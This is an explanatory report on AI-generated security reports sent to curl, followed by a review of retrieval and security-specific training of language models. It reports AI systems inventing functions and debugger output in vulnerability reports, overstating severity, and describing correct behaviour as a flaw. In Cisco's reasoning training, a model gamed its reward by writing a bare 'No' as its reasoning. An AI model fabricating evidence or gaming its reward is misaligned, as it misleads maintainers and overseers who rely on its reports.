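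curl is an open-source program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in devices from phones to cars. In April 2019 the project began paying for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Such a scheme is called a bug bounty.

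Most reports were wrong even before language models wrote any of them. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022), Stenberg counted 129 reports in two years, and the team accepted 17 (13%) as vulnerabilities. He could dismiss most of the others quickly, but some required long arguments.

### A report about code that does not exist

Stenberg first complained about AI-written reports in January 2024. By July 2025 they made up about 20% of the year's submissions, according to his *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The project was receiving about two reports a week, and only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine. The AI-written share may be higher than 20%, because he suspected that models had also written some of the bad reports he attributed to people.

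One public example is titled "HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit". HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The opening, which Vulners' *curl* preserves, claims that a new attack corrupts curl's memory and might let an attacker run code. The copy in BugBoard's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* has numbered sections, a debugger command, a detection rule and advice on defence, like a professional security assessment. Its main claims fall apart when compared with the software:

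- **The flaw.** The report blames a loop in which streams (parallel transfers on one connection) depend on each other. HTTP/2 allowed one stream to depend on another, but the final HTTP/3 standard dropped that system.
- **The location.** The report places the fault in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The ngtcp2 library is real, and curl can use it, but it handles the transport layer beneath HTTP/3. A separate library, nghttp3, handles HTTP/3 itself. The function's name is a plausible combination of real parts, but ngtcp2 has no such function.
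- **The evidence.** The report gives a valid command for gdb, a debugger, and then states that the crash overwrote a return address. Anyone can write both without ever seeing a crash.

In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg debunks an unnamed report that sounds like this one. The function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugger session and memory values were made up.

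Language models probably invent function names the same way they invent CVE numbers. A maintainer can search the source code for a function in seconds, but refuting a whole report takes longer because it may require building the software and trying to cause the reported crash.

### The bounty ends and the reports improve

A bug bounty pays for correct reports without penalising wrong ones, so it rewards guessing, like a test that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. If the reward were $500 and a machine-written report had a 2% chance of acceptance (both figures are invented), the sender would earn an average of $10 per report, however many hours the maintainers spent reviewing it.

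curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026. By then AI tools were producing useful reports as well as invented ones. In one week of December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, recorded six reports, of which two were clearly slop and one was a real problem. Researchers had used AI tools to find all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) dates the change to around March 2026. In April, his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, slightly higher than before the surge in AI reports. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring. Yet curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all of which involved AI to some extent.

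| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2022 | 129, or about 1.2 a week | 13% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day by May | 15–16% in April |

The volume for May 2026 comes from a passage of *The pressure* that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*.

The end of the bounty may have discouraged people who were only guessing, but better tools are a more convincing explanation for most of the improvement. Reports became more frequent after the bounty ended. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in a poll they had seen the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed the trend were probably more likely to reply.

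As the confirmation rate rose from 5% to 15–16%, the number of reports the team had to assess for each real vulnerability fell from about 20 to six or seven. This did not reduce the team's work, because far more reports arrived and a detailed, mostly accurate one takes longer to assess than an obvious invention. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*), compared with 111 in its first 24 years. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest.

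Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security, a security company, that shows reviewing AI findings can cost far more than producing them. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labour.

### Forty-five claims in one email

Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October 2026, and on 5 November the scanner sent an automated email disclosing "45 security vulnerabilities". It rated one of them Medium and 44 Low, and listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

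| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11.1% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Issue described backwards | 1 | 2.2% |

Of the 45 vulnerabilities the scanner reported, 41 (91.1%) were real problems in the code, but only 5 (11.1%) were actual vulnerabilities. The maintainers also lowered the scanner's one Medium rating to Low.

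The most dangerous error was the backwards finding, which presented curl's correct behaviour as a flaw. A maintainer who applied the recommended fix would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

Earlier in 2026, curl confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and about 43% described ordinary bugs, so nearly 60% described real defects. For the scanner, that total was 91%. Its share of confirmed vulnerabilities was lower, at 11% (5 of 45), but two more confirmations would have raised it to 15.6%. curl had recently raised its threshold for a Low vulnerability, which could explain why two findings were not confirmed.

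These figures measure only precision. The maintainers had not yet assessed the 23 findings that the scanner classed as ordinary bugs, so some of those might be vulnerabilities.

### When a bug is a vulnerability

A bug is a fault that makes software behave incorrectly. It is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to cause harm. A developer can often confirm a bug by running the code, but the code alone doesn't show who could exploit it or whether anyone uses the software in the way the attack requires.

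Stenberg describes a dispute that shows the difference in *Category Archives*, a collection of his security posts. When curl connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate matches the name in the address. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `shop.example.com`. Because of a bug, some builds of curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot. The project fixed the bug in December 2025 and added tests.

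To exploit the bug, an attacker would need all of the following:

1. The victim's program has to request an address that begins with a dot, such as `https://.example.com/`.
2. The victim's computer has to find a server for that name. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so someone would usually have to add an entry on the computer itself.
3. The attacker has to control that server and hold a wildcard certificate for the same domain.

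The curl team considered this combination too unlikely to count as a vulnerability. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which agreed with curl in June 2026.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability also depends on what the documentation says. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and sent Stenberg a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, which they rated Low, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. A programmer who reads the documentation knows to avoid them, so the team counted them as false positives.

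The project's own threshold for what counts as a vulnerability also affects the result. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and treat any odd result as a vulnerability. He wants to reject more such reports because every CVE means security teams around the world have to check and update their copies of curl. But the project can't dismiss all vulnerabilities rated Low, because a reporter can appeal and another organisation may then issue the CVE.

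The 11.1% therefore measures agreement with curl's maintainers at a time when they were becoming stricter. They also have a reason to set a high threshold, because they are overworked and each confirmed vulnerability needs an advisory. MITRE's decision supports their judgement in one case, but no independent reviewer has checked the 36 findings that they classed as ordinary bugs. By contrast, a dispute over whether a function exists has one correct answer.

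Even the maintainers sometimes find it hard to tell whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a vulnerability one Friday in April 2026, then changing his mind and calling it "just a bug".

People who report flaws overstate the danger, just as the models do. In 2020–2022, when people wrote the reports, 13% were confirmed, close to the scanner's 11%. The similar rates don't mean that people and the scanner were equally good, since many of the older reports described nothing wrong at all, but they do show that overstating the danger is an old habit. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

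### Judging severity

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses four severity levels for accepted vulnerabilities (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and rejects CVSS, the numerical scoring system used in CTIBench's severity tests. Other organisations still assign CVSS scores to curl's flaws, and the results can differ greatly.

In June 2026 curl published CVE-2026-10536, a real flaw in its code for HTTP/2 stream dependencies. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) says the flaw occurs when an application sets up such a dependency, resets the transfer and then closes it. curl then uses memory that it has already released. The necessary options are "extremely rarely used". The release fixed 18 flaws, including this one, and SecurityWeek reports that four were Medium severity and 14 Low. But *JLSEC-2026-1197* (2026), an entry in the Julia programming language's security database,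 rates the same flaw Critical, at 9.8 out of 10. That score is based on the assumption that anyone on the network could easily exploit the flaw without help from a user, and it doesn't reflect how few applications use those options.

Similar disagreements predate the surge in AI-written reports. In December 2024, several security websites described a flaw as "CRITICAL" although curl had rated it Low, as Stenberg (2024) told users in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*.

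The OSS Scanner has also found a serious flaw. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report CVE-2026-92392, which the team confirmed within hours. An attack starts when a victim uploads a file to a malicious server:

1. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer.
2. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the memory that described it.
3. The application releases that memory.
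4. While closing the connection, curl stores new data from the server in the same place.
5. curl follows the old pointer, finds the attacker's data and may run the attacker's code.

A successful attack would have the worst result a flaw can cause, but it would need an upload of about 135 KB, a particular pattern of memory use that varies between systems, and a payload of roughly 23 bytes. A crash is much more likely. The team therefore rated the flaw High instead of Critical. Stenberg notes that curl had published only two other High-severity vulnerabilities since 2021.

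### What a reproducer proves

A reproducer is a script or small program that triggers a fault on the maintainer's own machine. For CVE-2026-10536, it could be a short program that sets up the dependency, resets the transfer and closes it, run under a memory checker such as Valgrind. If the checker detects that curl used freed memory, the fault is real, whether a person or a language model wrote the report.

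The HTTP/3 report described a debugger session instead. A model can invent a program's output, but anyone who runs a reproducer will see that a nonexistent function doesn't crash. Running the reproducer therefore catches the kind of invention the curl project received in 2025, just as running a detection query on stored logs shows what the query finds.

Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's work. According to Stenberg, it now takes "just a prompt or two", and good ones have become common. The report of CVE-2026-92392 included a complete software environment in which the team could watch the attack work. Maintainers can turn a reproducer into a permanent test that catches the same fault if it returns.

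Every finding in the November scan came with a reproducer, but only five of the 45 were vulnerabilities. Running a reproducer can show that curl accepts `.example.com`, for example, but not that an attacker could make this happen or which behaviour is correct. If a model misunderstands what curl should do, its reproducer may run without error and show curl working as intended.

Even with reproducers, maintainers therefore still have to answer the questions that need the most judgement. Long reports make this harder, and Stenberg says each one now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. He asks researchers to begin with a few sentences of their own on what the problem is and what harm it causes, partly because anyone who can't write them probably doesn't understand the flaw.

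Many of the November findings also included proposed fixes. A few of these fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the problem and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still unresolved on 18 November.

### Flaws that other scans missed

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE, a company that sells AI security scanning, then ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that six of them became CVEs within days, all rated Low, and that the maintainers judged one to be a false positive and the rest to be minor bugs. By AISLE's count, 28 of the 29 reports (97%) described real defects and 21% described vulnerabilities.

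Aisle then carried out a full audit, and curl's release of 14 October fixed 18 more vulnerabilities that Aisle had found. In one account, Aisle attributes 24 CVEs to the audit, but in another it gives 24 as the number in the whole October release. The first figure may include the six from August. Aisle's total over about a year was 35, and Stenberg confirms that no other group or person has found as many in curl.

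The August result is good evidence that the other scans had missed real flaws, because Stenberg had published their empty results before Aisle sent its reports, and curl's maintainers, not Aisle, decided which findings counted. The result is weaker evidence for Aisle's claim that its system is better, because nobody has published how much computing time each tool used or the confidence threshold each used for reporting a finding. Stenberg suspected that Mythos had a high threshold because its May report had few false positives among the ordinary bugs it listed.

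Aisle's system missed flaws too. Anthropic's scanner found the High vulnerability three weeks after Aisle's August reports, and its November scan found five more vulnerabilities after Aisle's audit. Developers change curl every day, so a few of these flaws may have been new. But a scan that finds nothing is poor evidence that no flaws remain. Ten weeks after Mythos found nothing more, another scanner from the same company found 41 real defects in curl.

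## What document retrieval and security-specific training change

Developers have two common ways to give a language model security knowledge it lacks. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. With further training, developers use a large body of security text to change the model's parameters. Only retrieval can supply a fact published this morning, but further training may improve how the model interprets the description of a flaw.

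### How retrieval works

A typical system works as follows:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages, often a few hundred characters long.
2. A second neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into an embedding too.
4. The software ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
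5. It adds the top few passages to the prompt, and the model generates an answer in the usual way.

Embeddings work poorly for CVE numbers, which have no meaning to compare. Keyword search handles them better because it rewards exact matches. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined the two:

score = α × keyword score + (1 − α) × embedding similarity

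The researchers added 1 to the score of any passage containing the CVE number in the question. In an invented example, keywords and similarity count equally (α = 0.5). The right record scores 0.6 for keywords and 0.7 for similarity, while a record about another flaw in the same browser scores 0.8 for both. The wrong record would rank first, by 0.80 to 0.65, but the added 1 raises the right record's score to 1.65.

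Borah and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on 466 true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities:

| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Passages from embedding search | 57.6% |
| Embedding and keyword search | 62.5% |
| The same, with matching of CVE numbers | 72.7% |
| Context prepared by hand | 82.8% |

Without evidence, the model answered "false" every time, so the 59.2% doesn't reflect any knowledge. With ordinary retrieval, it did slightly worse. Better search recovered much of the loss, but even with hand-prepared context the model got 17% of the statements wrong, and better search can't fix those errors. For example, it repeatedly got wrong a statement that placed CVE-2024-5022 in Firefox for iOS, even though the search had found the right record, which names a different Mozilla browser, Focus for iOS.

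### Nine tasks with and without retrieval

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CTIConnect*, tested retrieval on a wider range of threat-intelligence work. Their benchmark has 1,860 questions in three categories:

- **Linking catalogues (1,139 questions).** The model matches an entry in one catalogue to an entry in another. One of the catalogues is CAPEC, MITRE's list of common attack patterns.
- **Labelling reports (380).** The model reads a passage from a threat report and names the ATT&CK techniques or CWE weaknesses it describes.
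- **Combining reports (341).** The model uses several companies' reports to profile an attacker, trace the history of a malware family or reconstruct a campaign.

For each category, Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary embedding search with a version adapted to the task. To link catalogues, the model rewrites the description in the target catalogue's vocabulary before searching. To label a report, it splits the passage into separate actions and searches for each one. To combine reports, software lists the names of groups, malware and other entities in each report, replaces aliases such as Cozy Bear with one standard name, and looks for reports that share names.

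These are the average scores of ten models, the newest of which is GPT-5, on 691 of the questions. The first six rows are F1 scores, and an LLM judge graded the last three:

| Task | No retrieval | Ordinary | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE to CWE | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| CWE to CVE | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| CAPEC to ATT&CK | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| CWE to CAPEC | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Report to ATT&CK | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
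| Report to CWE | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Campaign timeline | – | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Attacker profile | – | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Malware history | – | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Retrieval helps most with the links between catalogues, which are partly arbitrary facts that a model would otherwise have to reproduce from training. It helps much less with identifying what a report describes.

The results for CVE and CWE numbers should be treated with caution. GPT-5 scored only 0.15 on CVE-to-CWE questions without retrieval, but Cisco's researchers measured 73% for the same model on CTIBench's version of the task. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the gap. In their separate analysis, which split the questions by date, ordinary retrieval scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on both CVE tasks, but no model scored above 0.75 on either task in the main results. The two analyses agree on the CAPEC tasks, so those results are better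 evidence that adapting the search helps.

The near-perfect scores may also come from copying. A CAPEC entry lists the weaknesses the attack exploits, and if the stored passages include that list, the model only has to find the entry with the right number. Such a lookup would be useful to an analyst, but it doesn't show that the model has good judgement.

### Finding the right passage and using it

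A wrong answer can mean that the search missed the evidence or that the model misused it. For GPT-4o, Cheng and colleagues measured both the hit rate, which shows how often the search found the right evidence, and the final score:

| Category | Search | Hit rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking catalogues | Ordinary | 0.845 | 0.677 |
| Linking catalogues | Adapted | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| Labelling reports | Ordinary | 0.790 | 0.610 |
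| Labelling reports | Adapted | 0.890 | 0.655 |
| Combining reports | Ordinary | 0.733 | 0.533 |
| Combining reports | Adapted | 0.763 | 0.573 |

GPT-4o scored only 0.03 on linking without retrieval, so almost all of its correct answers with retrieval depended on the retrieved evidence. If the score is the share of correct answers, ordinary search missed the right entry for about 15 of every 100 questions, and the model had the right entry but chose another for about 17 more. The right entry ranked 4.2 on average, often below several similar ones. Rewriting the description moved the right entry up the list and nearly eliminated both kinds of failure. Two general improvements helped much less. Using another model to reorder the results raised the score to 0.708, and searching in several rounds raised it to 0.732.

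For report labelling, the adapted search found the evidence 89% of the time, but the score was still only 0.655. Extra catalogue entries can lower the score because each one is a possible wrong answer. GPT-5 scored 0.83 for naming techniques without retrieval, 0.74 with ordinary retrieval and 0.90 with adapted retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without retrieval, scoring 0.63, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 with retrieval.

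Stronger models also make better use of the same evidence. In 100 selected cases, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89% when the search returned the right evidence, while Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 scored 61%. When the evidence was wrong, GPT-5 scored 42% by relying on what it had learned in training, compared with 18% for Llama-3-8B.

A model may also stick to an outdated fact when a newer one is available. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this outside security with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Search raised accuracy on true-or-false claims by 27–42 percentage points. But models often answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. Those answers were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page.

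This comparison alone doesn't prove that reading the page prevents errors, since models may read the page for some kinds of questions and skip it for others. In a smaller experiment that gives better evidence, Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. In some of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the new club ranked above the old one in earlier layers but fell below it in the last few. An analyst could see the same failure with a corrected advisory if the search finds the new version range but the model gives the one it learned in training.

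### When the evidence is missing or false

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated cases by whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a plausible answer. The leading models of 2024 did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested the same question on 27 newer models, using the video game Minecraft. They asked about features added to the game after the date of the newest document in the collection. They ran 13 of the models both with and without written reasoning, giving 40 set-ups. In 38 of these, one round of retrieval significantly raised the share of questions on which the model admitted that it lacked the answer. Letting models request up to two more rounds barely changed accuracy on answerable questions (68.5% and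 69.3%), but it significantly lowered the share of these admissions in 30 set-ups, to an average of 46.4% across all 40.

Some models denied that the new features existed. When asked how much protection "copper horse armor" gives, Qwen3-32B replied that the game had no such item. A security assistant with last month's database could call a real new CVE number fake. This might be more harmful than inventing a description, because the user may stop looking.

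False evidence causes a different problem. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited a correct passage so that it supported a wrong answer. Three small models were told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, but they still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers (about 26% of all questions) repeated the planted error. The instruction didn't help much because the passage contained enough information for an answer, even though that answer was false. Checking for conflicts between the passage and the model's own knowledge reduced the share of questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers.

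Retrieval is a good way to supply facts that a model lacks, including recent ones, if the search finds them and the source is right. It doesn't reliably prevent unsupported inferences, and retrieving irrelevant or false passages can cause errors the model wouldn't otherwise make.

### Foundation-Sec: training on security text

Foundation-Sec is a family of eight-billion-parameter models from Cisco. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes the base model. Cisco made it by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, training it to predict the next token in security text.

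To gather that text, the researchers ran a web crawler that followed links only from pages relevant to security. They judged relevance with a list of about 800 terms, which let in many unrelated pages, and then with a small classifier. The classifier had learned from 26,000 documents that another language model had labelled, and its F1 on new documents was 0.924. The researchers also removed repeated paragraphs and personal data, and included extra copies of good material on attackers' methods. About 4 TiB of raw data became 25 GiB of text, or 5.1 billion tokens. (Cisco's later report gives the total as 8 billion.)

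Ordinary quality filters would have removed some of the most useful text. CVE descriptions are full of code, abbreviations and incomplete sentences, so a filter for good English may reject them. The researchers dropped most of their filters after finding that they excluded pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases. A general model whose developers filtered more strictly may have seen less of this text, which is another possible reason it struggles with rare terms.

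Cisco's own tests compared the result with the original Llama and with larger general models:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, CVE to CWE | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| CyberMetric (general security) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| SecBench (general security) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% | 80.0% |

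The extra training improved the classification of flaws by nine points, but not general security knowledge. On MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, the score fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini isn't quite even, because only the base models' prompts included worked examples, five in each.

### The reasoning version

In January 2026, Cisco released a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the base model learned from about two million examples with written reasoning, which the researchers generated with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter of the examples were about security, and much of the rest was mathematics and code. In the second stage, the model produced five answers to each question,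 and a program rewarded the correct ones.

At first the model learned to skip the reasoning. It could write only "No" in the reasoning space and still get the reward, because the program checked only the final answer. The researchers added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty depends on the form of the reasoning, not on whether it supports the answer, so the training does not directly correct unsupported inference.

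Cisco again ran the tests. Llama here is Meta's own chat version of the 8B model, and Qwen-3-8B is a general model of the same size from Alibaba:

| Test | Foundation-Sec reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, CVE to CWE | 75.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 72.8% |
| Newer flaws to CWE | 70.4% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 70.1% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 69.1% | 60.7% | 64.9% | 81.9% |
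| CTIBench, severity | 85.6% | 81.1% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| CTIBench, techniques (F1) | 49.1% | 13.2% | 40.8% | 57.8% |
| Multi-step threat questions | 41.1% | 33.5% | 39.5% | 64.3% |
| MMLU, security questions | 78.2% | 76.8% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| CyberMetric | 84.3% | 85.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% |
| SecBench | 72.5% | 74.9% | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| SecEval (general security) | 84.8% | 83.2% | 88.6% | 92.3% |

Despite its small size, Foundation-Sec narrowly beat GPT-5 on both tests of weakness labels, but it lost on the other eight tests. Qwen-3-8B, which had no special security training, beat Foundation-Sec on five of the ten.

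The test on newer flaws helps rule out simple memorisation. CTIBench's flaws date from 2024, so their official labels could have been in Cisco's training text. The newer test has 3,000 entries from 2024 and 2025 that Yang and colleagues describe as unseen, and Foundation-Sec still scored 23 points higher than Llama. It had probably learned how the official catalogues tend to classify flaws, which is a mix of better judgement and familiarity with a convention.

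The benefit of written reasoning is harder to isolate. An earlier chat version of Foundation-Sec scored 70.4% on CTIBench's weakness labels and 35.8% on techniques, and the reasoning version scored about 5 and 13 points higher. But the reasoning version was also trained on hundreds of thousands of new security examples, which could account for some of the gains.

IBM's specialist models show the same uneven pattern. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) trained models on security questions with detailed answers. Their 20-billion-parameter model scored 87.4% on CTIBench's weakness labels, up from 69.0% for the general model it was built on. Its score on CyberMetric fell slightly, from 90.2% to 89.1%. Several labels often fit the same flaw, so a score of 87.4% suggests that the model learned which one the catalogue usually uses or had been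 trained on some of the answers.

The 87.4% isn't comparable with Cisco's 75.3%. On this task, IBM measured 63.3% for Qwen-3-8B and Cisco measured 54.2%. Other general models also scored eight or nine points higher in IBM's tests than in Cisco's.

### Can training on new facts cause errors?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 8,000 facts the models knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before. In the main experiment, with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, accuracy on these other facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. There was no such fall when the researchers trained only on known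 facts, so the new facts caused the loss of accuracy.

The amount of forgetting depended on the names in the new facts. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the city-like names with random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. CVE numbers might therefore be safer to teach than the names of hacking groups, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test CVE numbers, which resemble one another far more than random codes do.

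Self-distillation reduced the loss to about 2 points. This method keeps a copy of the model from before it learns the new facts and, during training, penalises the model when its probabilities move away from the copy's. The model still learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty.

Cisco trained Foundation-Sec with continued pretraining on billions of tokens, which is different from fine-tuning on short questions. The model's small drops in score on MMLU and SecBench are consistent with some forgetting, but they don't show that it hallucinates more.

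Fine-tuning can also fail to teach a model new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data, but none about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. New malware and hacking groups often have such names, so retrieval is a better way to give a model information about them.

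### Have general models caught up?

The best general models outscore the small specialists on most published tests of security knowledge. Foundation-Sec's remaining lead, in weakness labels, had nearly disappeared by spring 2026. That spring, Berriche and colleagues measured 75.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the CTIBench task where Cisco had measured 75.3% for its reasoning model. The test conditions differed, so this is a rough tie. Neither Cisco's tests nor IBM's include the leading general models of late 2026.

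General models still have gaps in narrow subjects. *CyberCertBench* (2026) found that leading models scored nearly perfectly on some general security tests. But on questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for securing industrial control systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 80% pass mark, with 81%. Since the standards are published documents, retrieval might close much of this gap without further training.

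*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that security needs specialist models. In its tests on web applications, six leading general models found only 4–8% of the known flaws, while specialised agents found more than half in each family of flaws. But those agents also followed a professional testing method and had software to confirm their findings. The result is good evidence for building a method and checks into the system, but it doesn't show that a specialist model would beat a general one given the same method and software.

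The distinction between general and specialist models is also becoming less clear. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted version of a general model that OpenAI adapted for security work. Google's Sec-Gemini combines a general model with live threat intelligence, and Google reports that it scored about 86% on both of the CTIBench tasks that Cisco used to test its base model.

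Small specialised models still have some practical advantages. Levi and colleagues point out that companies can run them on their own machines, which keeps sensitive logs in-house, and that commercial models may refuse legitimate security requests. A company running a small model may gain more from improving its retrieval than from switching to a larger model. On CTIConnect's CAPEC-to-ATT&CK task, Llama-3-8B with adapted retrieval scored 0.93, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5 with ordinary retrieval.

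## The same tests in law, medicine and other fields

Security depends heavily on arbitrary numbers, and its catalogues change constantly, so its tests might exaggerate how often models err in specialised fields. Two benchmarks cover several fields with largely the same method in each. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the sources that a model cites support its claims. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks short factual questions and measures how often a model guesses when it should abstain. Both show whether the same kinds of error occur in law and medicine, but they can't show whether security is harder because neither treats it as a separate field.

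### Checking citations against the full text

HalluHard has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and 50 are modelled on past California bar exams. GPT-5-mini generated the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers. Another model generates a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

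In law, medicine and research, the marking has four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims with their citations, and the researchers sample five from each answer.
2. Software searches the web for evidence and downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs.
3. It keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. An LLM judge decides whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and whether its text supports the claim.

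A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

This test mainly measures factual consistency with a source. A true statement about a drug counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong guideline for it, and a claim that repeats an outdated guideline passes. A hallucination rate of 86% on medical questions therefore doesn't mean that 86% of the statements were false.

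For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if it contains an invented package, function or argument. For example, `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` calls a real Python function with an argument that doesn't exist. The nonexistent function in the HTTP/3 report to curl is the same kind of error.

To test the judge, two postgraduates independently checked about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of citations and 87.9% of decisions about content. An older method, which reads only the short extracts in search results, agreed on 81.8% of the content decisions. The sample was small and included no legal or medical claims, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

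### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without web search. These are the hallucination rates, in percent:

| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
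| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

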